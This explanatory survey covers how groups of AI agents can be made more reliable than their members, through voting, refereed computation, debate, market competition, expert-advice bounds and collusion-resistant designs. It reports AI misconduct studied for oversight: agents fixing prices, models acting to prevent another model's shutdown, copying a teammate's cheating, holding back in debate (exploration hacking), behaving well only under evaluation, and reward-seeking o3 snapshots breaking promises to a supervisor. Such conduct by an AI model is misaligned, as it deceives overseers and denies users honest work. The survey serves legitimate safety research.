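Sunkaraneni and colleagues allow several good actions at each step. Their bound requires that at least one proposal keeps the solution valid and brings it closer to completion, and that the comparing model usually selects such a proposal. The total chance of failure is then at most the sum of the chances at each step, so 50 steps that each fail at most 0.1% of the time have a total failure rate of at most 5%. However, the comparing model has to be informative at every state the system reaches, and an adversary in the discussion could undermine that. *Towards a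 Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists as an open question when a group of agents is more reliable than its members, and says that extending Condorcet's theorem to structured interaction requires new theory.

Direct tests are scarcer. Christiano added the approval vote to a public implementation of his plan, but working code doesn't show that aligned agents can recognise a bad agent. The plan became known as iterated amplification. When Christiano and Amodei described it for OpenAI, they said they had explored it only in a preliminary way.

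With funding from Christiano, Richard Möhn studied whether the plan needs explicit reliability amplification. *Announcing the Farlamp project* proposes deliberately making the overseer, the system that supervises the learner, fail and measuring the effect on the overall failure rate. Christiano had noted that training might provide some protection. If an agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1, an overseer that fails at random 1% of the time changes the average reward by at most 0.01, so the agent should still learn to avoid very bad actions.

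Möhn's first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, found that the learner became more reliable than its overseer. This is encouraging for random failures, which training can average out, but an overseer that always fails on the same inputs would teach the learner to fail on them too. The model was tiny, and Möhn, who left alignment research in 2020, wrote that the experiments yielded few other insights.

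## Using agents' opposed interests: debate and competition

Voting, boosting and Christiano's scheme all assume a limit on how often agents fail or how many are bad. Other theorems rely on incentives instead. If two agents want different outcomes, each has a reason to expose what the other hides, and even a weak judge may be able to benefit from that.

### Finding the first wrong step

Suppose a client pays two companies to run the same long program, and they report different results. The client can't rerun the whole program itself. But both companies started from the same state and ended in different ones, so there must be a first step where they diverged. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how a client can find that step and so identify the correct result, as long as at least one company is honest.

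The 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, which MAKER solved, takes 1,048,575 moves. If two companies disagree about the final position, the client asks both for the position halfway through. If their answers match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. Twenty such questions narrow the dispute to a single move, which the client checks. To stop the companies from changing their answers, the client makes each one send a hash of each position, a short fingerprint that the company can't later match to a different position.

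This method needs only f + 1 members to tolerate f bad ones, compared with 2f + 1 for a majority vote, because the client checks the disputed step instead of counting votes. If two agents each lapse independently on 1% of tasks, the result is wrong at most 0.01% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a majority vote of three such agents.

If both companies return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. *Specular* (2022), which applies the method to blockchains, therefore assumes that the two servers don't collude. The client would also accept a wrong answer if both servers made the same mistake by accident, so the co-failure rate β is again a lower limit on the error rate.

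*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts the method to machine learning, where a company might cut a training run short or insert a backdoor. The referee finds the first training step at which two companies' results differ, then the first operation that differs within that step, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A cryptographic proof of correctness, by contrast, takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program.

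The method requires honest companies to get the same result, down to the last bit. Different chips often add numbers in different orders, and rounding then changes the sum. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which made a small Llama model about 60% slower. Two honest agents writing a market analysis have no common sequence of steps to compare, so this kind of referee can't help them.

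A judge can also use two opponents to compare AI models. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. Two helpers, one of them honest, report what the models predict and what the experiments show. If they disagree about a value, the researcher checks it and from then on trusts the helper who was right. One experiment is therefore enough, whereas earlier methods with a single untrusted helper needed on the order of a hundred to compare the models to within one percentage point.

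The researcher can even get a model whose error rate is at most, say, 1.1 times that of the better one, however small both rates are. But the helpers may have to do an enormous amount of work, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this.

Their definition assumes that one helper follows the rules. They note that such protocols often seem to work when both helpers are merely selfish and have opposite goals, but they don't prove this in general.

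### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on opposite goals from the start. In a zero-sum game, two agents answer a question and take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

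One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169, and the rules also require her to state how many are below 500. If she gives the correct number, 95, she is committed to 74 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to that half, Alice has to split it again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, such as 511. The judge tests it and finds it is 7 × 73. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

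Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomical amount of time. In an early experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

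The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can point to the right half only if he can count the primes in it himself, which a real debater may not be able to do.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described deb

ate experiments with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

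Testing whether a number is prime shows how it arises. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor of x. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor x to say which, and widely used encryption relies on that being infeasible. He can only guess, and he will probably pick a range that contains no factor, in which case Alice wins.

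### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim that she thinks he has misjudged and say whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat the procedure on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

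Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims and neither player can tell which one is false. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is then off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, he will be off by only about 0.01. Alice's reward is proportional to his error, so she earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

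This makes an honest prover's task harder, since Bob can cast a little doubt on everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most a small amount ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε.

For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least 15 of the 60 favourable studies, a quarter of them, must be flawed to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must be correct, has a ρ of 100. If one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step is still 99% likely to be right, but the proof has certainly failed. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than it suits long chains of reasoning.

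The main theorem compares the rewards for honest and dishonest play. If an argument has d levels of subclaims and Alice can answer all of them correctly, then she can earn, on average, at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The slack η shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. This second bound holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. If no stable argument exists for a true claim, the method may reject the claim, but it doesn't start rewarding false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected the original proof, which had defined stability incorrectly.

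Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if she uses few subclaims at each level. The bound on his work contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find such a Bob. The proof constructs him step by step by comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would still have to find one.

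### Training that comes close to honesty

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the tolerance matters. Let α be the shortfall that training leaves, meaning how far each player remains from the best it could do. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this shortfall adds up to

2αρ^(d+1)

to the bound on Alice's error rate. With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρ^(d+1) is 4,096. A shortfall of one in a million adds 0.8 percentage points, which is harmless. A shortfall of one in ten thousand adds 82 points, and the guarantee is then worthless. The final round alone can pay up to 1, so training would have to be accurate to a tiny fraction of the sums at stake.

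The tolerance is so small because Alice's guaranteed reward for complete honesty is only 1/4,096. A developer could notice a failure because Alice's average reward would fall below that level, but this check works only if Bob is playing nearly as well as he can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

Even successful training guarantees correct answers only on average over the training questions. A prover that is right 95% of the time could still be wrong on the few questions where an error would help it most.

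Debate also doesn't account for every aim an agent might have in a conversation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can answer honestly and still disclose information that it shouldn't. An agent with partly shared aims might do this, or choose true statements that serve its own aims. The debate theorems assume that training has replaced such aims with a desire to win.

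### Models that each favour one drug

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) takes the agents' aims as given. Its theorems come closest of any in this field to partial alignment in the sense of partly shared aims. The paper represents aims as utilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how good an action is for someone in a given situation.

In the paper's main example, a doctor consults AI models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each model prefers treatments that help the patient but also favours its own company's drug. The table below uses invented numbers and gives this bias towards the company's drug a value of 0.3.

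| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Utility for company A's model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Utility for company B's model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Utility for company C's model | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average of the three models | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Each model favors its own company's drug, and two of the three would recommend the wrong one. But the average of their scores for each drug is always exactly 0.1 above its benefit to the patient, so ranking the drugs by average score gives the correct order. The biases cancel in the ranking because exactly one company sells each drug.

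Collina and colleagues call their general condition approximate market alignment. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here U₁ to U_k are the models' utilities, u is the user's, and ε measures the distance between aims, not an error rate. Geometrically, the user's utility must lie close to the convex hull of the models' utilities, the set of all their weighted averages. Nobody needs to know the weights, and no single model has to be well aligned.

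In the example, ε is zero. If company C doesn't offer a model, the average of the other two companies' models overrates drugs A and B by 0.15 relative to drug C. The best constant leaves an error of half that difference, so ε rises to 0.075.

### The game and its guarantees

The theorems describe the market as a game:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will reply to anything the user might write. In practice, this means releasing a model with fixed parameters.
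2. The user learns what the rules are and decides how to question the models.
3. A case comes up. The models know things about it that the user doesn't.
4. The user talks to the models and chooses an action.
5. The user and all the providers receive their utilities from that action.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of rules from which no provider can gain by changing its own rule alone. Let V be the utility that the user would get from a single perfectly aligned model. The main result is that in every equilibrium,

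user's utility ≥ V − 2ε

To see why, suppose the models in the example withhold their information from the doctor, who prescribes drug C. If any one of them revealed everything, the doctor would switch to drug A. Utility would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 for company A's model and from 0.4 to 0.6 for company B's, but fall from 0.7 to 0.6 for company C's. Companies A and B would each gain if their model revealed everything, so withholding is not an equilibrium.

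In general, no provider in an equilibrium gains by switching to the most helpful rule, so the weighted average of the providers' utilities doesn't rise either. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of the user's utility before and after the switch. The user can therefore gain at most 2ε from the switch, which is the bound.

This argument works only if the switch leads to the same outcome whichever provider makes it. Otherwise the providers would be comparing the equilibrium with different alternatives, and the weighted average would be meaningless. Collina and colleagues prove three theorems that guarantee this condition in different ways.

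In the simplest setup, the user talks to all the models and then acts on everything learned from them. This setup requires that a perfectly aligned model be able to lead the user to the exact best action, for instance because messages are long enough to convey everything the model knows. It then doesn't matter which model supplies the information.

Another theorem requires only that an aligned model could teach the user roughly how good each action is. But the user must always report their current estimates honestly and choose actions somewhat randomly, with better ones more likely. What the user knows and what the models know must also overlap, so that each adds less once the other is known. The theorem also allows an extra loss, which shrinks very slowly as conversations get longer. With three possible actions, keeping the loss from random choice and the largest estimation term at 0.05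 each would take about 3 × 10²⁸ rounds of conversation. The theorem shows that the result doesn't depend on perfect learning, but its numerical guarantees are of no practical use.

The most robust theorem changes how the user behaves. The user evaluates every model separately, picks the one that serves them best on average, and uses only that one. Any provider that switched to the most helpful rule would be chosen, with the same outcome, so the proof needs no further assumption about what the user can learn. However, the evaluation must show how the model will behave later, so a model that is helpful only during evaluation would break the guarantee.

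All three results assume that the providers really compete. In a counterexample by Collina and colleagues, a judge gets utility 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor always prefers conviction and a defence lawyer acquittal, yet their utilities add up exactly to the judge's. If each acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer labels every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones "innocent", which leaves the judge undecided about those defendants and willing to acquit. The judge is then right only two thirds of the time. A prosecutor who took the defence lawyer into account would do better by revealing who was guilty.

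### How many models it takes

The condition could also hold because developers aim for the right target and miss it in different directions. Collina and colleagues model this by drawing each model's utility at random, independently of the others, so that for every action and state its expected value equals the user's utility. The simple average of k models then satisfies the condition with probability at least 1 − δ if

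k > ln(2 × actions × states/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value. With 10 actions, 100 states, δ = 1% and ε = 0.05, the formula requires 2,442 models. The user could still lose 0.1, since the guarantee subtracts 2ε. Multiplying the number of states by 100 would raise the number of models only to 3,363, but halving ε would quadruple it.

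Far fewer than 2,442 frontier models have been developed independently. Even 2,442 may not be enough if the models' deviations are correlated, because correlation limits the effective number of models, as it does for votes. However, the formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer models may be enough, and unequal weights can do much better than a simple average.

### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of models come closer to a user's preferences than single models do. Their first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1 mini played the user, with instructions to judge like an everyday person with common sense. The same model played 100 differently misaligned agents, using reworded versions of those instructions. The best combination of all 100 agents with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than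 the best single agent's.

For MovieLens, a database of film ratings, the target was the average rating by real people. The best combination reduced the error by about 75%, or 71% if the weights had to add up to 1. Both kinds of combination left out most of the agents. When the weights could add up to any total, the best combination used about 18 of the 100 agents for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens.

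The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers from Americans and from nine language models to the same opinion survey questions. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people from each of four surveys and tried to reproduce each person's answers. The best non-negative combination of models consistently beat the best single model, and adding models generally helped.

These results support the basic idea, but they measure average error, whereas the condition limits the largest error. If a combination were perfect on 999 scenarios and completely wrong on one more, its mean squared error would be only 0.001, but ε would be 0.5 and the guarantee would be empty. Collina and colleagues note that the proof needs the condition only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under the most helpful rule. That makes the problem less serious, but the tests didn't measure the largest error on those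 outcomes either.

They also simulated the version of the game in which the user picks one provider, with up to six providers and small tables of utilities. In every case, even the worst equilibrium gave the user at least V − 2ε, and in some cases exactly V − 2ε. Going from one provider to two usually improved the result markedly.

In one of their invented markets, competition can work even though the condition fails. The market has three situations, each with a best policy worth 0.92 to the user and a compromise worth 0.78. All five providers get 0.70 from the compromise. Three of them get 0.95 from the best policy in one situation each, but only 0.10 in the other two. The remaining two always get 0.10 from the best policy. If the situations are equally likely, no provider would average more than about 0.38 by being fully helpful, so they would all rather stick to the compromise.

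But suppose they all offer the compromise. One provider can then win the user by offering the best policy in its favourite situation and the compromise elsewhere. A second can win the user back by matching that offer and adding the best policy in its own favourite situation, and a third can do the same. The user ends up with the best policy in every situation. The theorem guarantees at most 0.46 here, because every weighted average of the providers' utilities favours the compromise.

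### Biases that every model shares

No choice of weights can remove a bias that all the models share. Suppose every medical model overrates drugs by 0.2 compared with no treatment, perhaps because they all learned from the same literature. Every weighted average then overrates drugs by 0.2 too. Adding the best constant leaves an error of 0.1 on each option, so ε is 0.1 and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.2, the full size of the bias. Competition doesn't help a patient who would be slightly better off untreated, because no provider gains by saying so.

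For a bias to disappear, some models must be biased the other way, or each must favour something different, as the drug companies' models do. Kohli and Chen found that models from different developers share errors, which is a reason to doubt that biases will differ in this way on their own, although those studies measured mistakes and not aims.

The same problem may have affected the experiments. On MovieLens, a simple average of 100 agents did worse than the best single agent, although it should have been very accurate if the agents' deviations had been independent and centred on the target. All 100 agents were versions of one model, so they probably shared its misjudgements of human taste. In the ETHICS test, the same model also played the user, so any bias it had would not have shown up in the results.

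*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many users who differ from each other, and shows that the outcome depends on whether providers can treat them differently. If each provider can offer every user a separate conversation rule, a version of the condition that applies to each user separately protects all of them. If a provider must offer everyone the same rule, as with a model that anyone can download, the game can have equilibria in which no user learns anything useful, because a provider may withhold information from everyone if it dislikes what some users would do with it.

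Given some further assumptions, a stronger condition restores the guarantee for such public models. Each provider's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the users' utilities. On OpinionQA, the errors for this condition were about 40% larger than for the weaker one. The restored guarantee also uses a lower benchmark, an aligned model that knows only what all the providers know.

### Separate commitments

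In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its own rule alone, but providers may still gain by changing their rules together. In the invented market with three situations, competition gives every provider an average of 0.38 or less, while an agreement to offer only the compromise would give each of them 0.70. The user would then get 0.78 instead of 0.92. Any of the three providers with a favourite situation would gain by breaking the agreement once, but they might all keep it if they expected to meet again or could punish a defector.

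Market alignment gives some protection against collusion among providers. If the condition holds exactly and an agreement leaves the user worse off than an aligned model would, the weighted average of the providers' utilities is also lower. At least one provider with a positive weight must then prefer full honesty, so the others would have to compensate or threaten it to secure its cooperation. A company that secretly controlled all the models could overrule that preference. Whether AI agents would reach such agreements by themselves is a separate question.

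The providers must also commit to their rules before the conversations start. Collina and colleagues consider this realistic for current models, whose parameters stay fixed after release. They expect it to become less realistic as agents remember more between conversations and adjust their behaviour. They leave that case to other kinds of game theory.

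## Agents that adapt, wait or coordinate

The competition theorems require providers' rules to stay fixed after release. Prediction with expert advice, another branch of learning theory, drops that condition. The advisers may lie, plan together and react to everything that has happened so far, but the user can still do nearly as well as the best of them.

Suppose 16 advisers answer a yes-or-no question every morning, and the user learns the right answer every evening. One adviser is always right, but the user doesn't know which. The user follows the majority of the remaining advisers each morning and drops those who were wrong each evening. Whenever the majority is wrong, this at least halves the number of advisers left. Four halvings would leave only the adviser who is always right, so the user makes at most four mistakes, however long the advice goes on and whatever the other 15 do. With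 N advisers, the user makes at most log₂ N mistakes, so a million advisers can cause at most 19.

Byzantine agreement needs more than two thirds of the members to be good. Here 15 of the 16 members can be bad, because the evening's answer is a trusted check that replaces the honest majority.

Few users can count on having a perfect adviser. A more forgiving rule halves an adviser's weight after each error and follows the weighted majority. Each time the user is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer and gets halved, so the total falls to three quarters or less. An adviser who has made m mistakes still has a weight of 1/2ᵐ, and the total can't be smaller than that. The user's mistakes are therefore at most

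2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

If the best of 16 advisers errs on 10 of 1,000 questions, the user errs on at most 33. Choosing an adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to suitably adjusted weights, does better in the long run. Over T questions with N advisers, the expected number of mistakes exceeds the best adviser's by at most √((T/2) ln N). For 16 advisers, this bound is 37 extra mistakes in 1,000 questions (3.7%) and about 1,180 in a million (0.12%).

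This amplification is limited, since the user's performance approaches that of the best adviser but isn't guaranteed to exceed it. If every adviser fails on the same 5% of questions, so does the user. The comparison also uses only what actually happened. Suppose a patient negotiating agent would have won lower prices from a supplier after three months of firm offers. If the user followed a different agent for the first two months, the patient agent's record won't include those lower prices.

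The bound also requires the user to learn the right answers. If someone checks each decision with 10% probability, four detected mistakes correspond to an average of 40 actual ones, but only if the advisers can't predict which decisions will be checked. An adviser that can predict this will be right on the checked decisions and wrong on the others, and then the number of mistakes has no limit.

### When a single mistake is too many

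The bound limits the number of mistakes to four but doesn't limit their size. Suppose the 16 advisers approve payments. The 15 bad ones judge a thousand invoices of $100 correctly, then all approve a fraudulent transfer of $10 million. The user has made only one mistake, well within the bound. If no payment could exceed $100, the user could lose at most $400, but with transfers of this size the user could lose $40 million.

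Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so that people can notice a problem and retrain the system before the harm adds up. In a high-stakes setting, one decision, or a few made before anyone can react, can do unacceptable harm. Most invoices and most suggestions for the wording of an email are low-stakes, but giving an agent control of a power grid is high-stakes.

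According to AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, research on overseeing systems that people can't easily judge typically aims at guarantees for settings where single failures are not catastrophic. Even in those settings, an agent can do harm without making any mistakes that a reviewer would count. For example, the research adviser offers plausible solutions that leave openings for later exploits.

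AISI therefore asks for "unexploitable search", methods that force the agent to randomise over whatever side aims it might have. Suppose an attack needs openings in three separate tasks, and each task has 100 acceptable solutions, one of which leaves an opening. An agent that chooses freely can leave all three openings, but one that has to pick at random does so about once in a million attempts. Listing the acceptable solutions is the hard part, and AISI presents the methods that might achieve this as untested.

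### A mostly bad crowd and a few checks

In the advice problem, the user learned the answer to every question. That takes too much work for many tasks, and far fewer checks can be enough.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a crowd of n workers who rate n items, such as essays that other workers wrote. A fraction α of them rate reliably. The others may do anything, and they can be the large majority. The manager can judge a few items personally and wants a selection that contains almost all the good items and at most a fraction ε of bad ones. (Here ε is a tolerance chosen by the manager.)

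Ratings alone can't solve this if fewer than half of the workers are reliable. If 20% are, the rest can form four more groups of the same size, each with its own consistent but false set of ratings. Nothing in the ratings shows which of the five groups is honest, so somebody has to check the items. A simplified case shows why a few checks can be enough. Suppose each group submits a list of supposedly good items, the honest list is entirely good and each of the others is at least 30% bad. Checking 20 random items from a bad list then finds a bad one 99.9% of the time, so about 100 checks identify the honest list, however long the lists are.

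Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the work doesn't grow with n in the general problem either. Let α be the share of workers who are reliable and β the share of items that are good. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the manager must give 1/(βε²) ratings and each worker 1/(βα³ε⁴). If half of the items are good and ε is 10%, the manager's term is 200, whatever the share of reliable workers. If 20% of workers are reliable, each worker's term is 2.5 million. No person would rate that many essays, and the theorem would save work only with an even larger crowd. AI raters could do it more cheaply, and the bound may be pessimistic.

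The guarantee suits only low-stakes settings, because a selection that is 10% bad meets it even if the adversary picked the most harmful items for that 10%. The manager must also be able to tell good items from bad ones, which is easier for student essays than for plans to make the next AI system safe. Finally, α must be above zero, and a crowd of copies of one model may contain no reliable raters.

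Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, looks at a community in which users repeatedly decide whether to interact with each other. In one of his examples, players can do each other favours but can hardly tell whether they have received any. His protocol lets honest users interact reliably while limiting the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. The worst-case damage per user doesn't depend on the size of the community, and it grows more slowly than the average number of interactions. If it grew like the square root of that number, for instance, the damage over 10,000 interactions would equal that of 100 bad ones, or 1%.

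This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at the same time, so nobody has to define "honest" for the whole community. Two groups with incompatible tastes in films can both use the system, and each does almost as well as if it had known the best films for its members in advance. That is attractive for AI agents, whose users also want different things. But the limit on damage applies to each user, so a supplier that can easily create a thousand agents can do up to a thousand times as much damage. As with advice, a malicious user can also wait to do damage until the stakes are high, unless the system keeps the stakes of every interaction low.

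### Acting only when the hypotheses agree

When the stakes are too high for even one mistake, a user with 16 advisers and a trusted person to ask can avoid mistakes entirely. The user acts only when all the remaining advisers agree, and otherwise asks the trusted person. Since the perfect adviser is always among those remaining, a unanimous answer is always right. Each question exposes at least one bad adviser, who is then removed, so the user asks at most 15 questions.

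The drawback of this rule is that it can require many questions. With a million advisers, it may need up to 999,999 questions, whereas the majority rule would make at most 19 mistakes.

In 2021 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda applied a similar idea to imitation, where an agent learns to act as a particular person would. An agent trained in the usual way might copy the person faithfully during training and then do something else once it had the power to. Their learner never stops training. It keeps many hypotheses about how the person behaves and reweights them whenever it sees the person act. Before each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the person to act instead.

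For example, suppose an assistant can either answer an email or delete it, and three hypotheses are in the lead:

| | Answer | Delete | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 90% | 10% | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 80% | 20% | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 95% | 5% | – |
| What the learner does | 80% | 5% | 15% |

If one of the three hypotheses is correct, the learner is never more likely to take an action by itself than the person would be. The person may also delete the email when asked. If hypothesis 3 is correct, that adds 5% of 15%, so the total chance of deletion is 5.75%. In general, asking with probability q makes an action at most 1 + q times as likely as if the person had acted alone. These factors multiply over the steps, so the protection depends on questions becoming rare, as Cohen and colleagues prove they do.

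A hypothesis that imitates the person until some date and then turns harmful does no damage while the correct hypothesis is also among the leading ones. When the two disagree, the learner tends to ask the person, whose answer is evidence against the harmful hypothesis. Consensus sampling also relies on the smallest probabilities, but it cannot learn which models are bad.

The correct hypothesis must be in the leading group, however, and Christiano objected that ensuring this could take an astronomically large number of questions. Learners of this type usually favour simple hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's starting weight for each additional bit in its description. If harmful hypotheses can be 30 bits shorter than the correct one, each starts with about a billion times its weight. A leading group wide enough to include the correct hypothesis might then also include a huge number of harmful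 ones, each able to force questions at a different time. Christiano also asked what would happen if many such systems stopped to ask questions at the same moment, perhaps during an emergency.

Nobody knows how large the gap between the hypotheses would be in practice. Another obstacle is that ordinary training produces a single network rather than a ranked list of alternatives. Running even a dozen comparable networks side by side would multiply the compute needed for every action.

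### Can designers prevent collusion?

The advice bounds hold however much the bad advisers coordinate. Most of the other theorems, including those on independent voting and refereed computation, assume limits on coordination, so it matters whether designers can keep agents from colluding. Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky have given opposite answers to that question.

Drexler argued in 2022 that researchers too readily assume that several highly capable systems would act as one. In his view, collusion is fragile and designers can make it more so. They can use many systems with different training and knowledge, give them opposing roles, such as proposing a plan and finding its flaws, and reward those that expose collusion. They can also keep the systems from remembering earlier tasks, so that they can't return favours. He added that when a task requires separate components to communicate,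 people can study their messages.

The argument resembles an amplification theorem in which a single honest member is enough. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 20% chance of exposing a harmful plan, all ten stay silent 11% of the time, and thirty stay silent 0.1% of the time. The argument requires a trusted check that can tell a real exposure from a false alarm and, as before, it assumes independence. If one common factor decides whether all the reviewers speak up, thirty reviewers stay silent 80% of the time, as often as one would.

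Yudkowsky holds that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they are capable enough. Such systems could reason about each other's code and verify what the other is committed to doing. Even an AI designer and an AI checker with quite different aims could then make a deal and divide the gains, without exchanging messages that people could read or having to meet again. He excludes human-level agents from the claim because they can't verify commitments this way.

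Yudkowsky also objected to the design itself, because AIs that spy on each other have to think about deception and other minds. He would rather have a single system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds at all.

Much of the dispute is about how capable the systems are. Drexler's measures remove things that ordinarily help agents collude, such as repeated dealings and private messages, while Yudkowsky describes agents that can collude without them. One of Drexler's readers raised the earlier difficulty that a very capable system might behave so well under observation that its behaviour revealed nothing about what it would do in other circumstances. People would then also need to be able to read its internal workings. Drexler agreed with most of this.

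In measurements from 2025 and 2026, some agents coordinated without being asked to. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as it could, proposed to its competitors that they fix prices. Researchers at two University of California campuses found that several leading models sometimes acted to prevent another model's shutdown without being told to. Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheating. But Berdoz and colleagues' small models often failed to agree on a number even when they had good reason to.

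None of these experiments involved the silent deals that Yudkowsky has in mind. The agents that fixed prices did so through messages, which a designer can record or block, and a model can protect another model without any agreement between them. The results are still evidence against assuming that agents will act independently by default.

Agents can also collude by holding back. AISI points out that a debater might be able to find the counterargument that exposes a flaw but avoid finding it, which would lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. AISI calls this exploration hacking when it happens during training. It can occur even if the training objective is sound, meaning that every strategy with the highest reward is safe. To test for it, AISI suggests freezing one debater and training the other further against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that its opponent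 had not been holding back.

### Pleasing the grader as a common cause

Agents can also fail together without making a deal, because training has given them the same reason to behave well and that reason disappears for all of them at once. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The model might learn to do the task, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards, which earns the same score as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

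In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish models that follow their grader's preferences from models that follow their users'. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For a second copy, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader was described as rewarding, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

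The conflict between grader and users is essential because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same. So a model that wrote code in the grader's favourite style might have been trying to help the user.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. When the grader and users had opposite preferences about a certain Python construction, swapping those preferences changed how often the grader-trained model used it by 81 percentage points. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the training had not fully overcome an existing tendency.

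They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Little changed when the grader wasn't one of the two parties, which makes it less likely that later snapshots had merely become better at absorbing documents.

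Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

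Suppose three copies of the late snapshot decide by majority whether to keep the promise, and their errors are independent once their shared belief about the grader is fixed. If they believe the grader rewards honesty, voting lowers the failure rate from 9% to 2.3%. If they believe it rewards finishing the task, voting raises the failure rate from 87% to 95%. A developer who tested the panel only under the first belief would see the amplification expected from the theorem and miss the increase in failures under the second.

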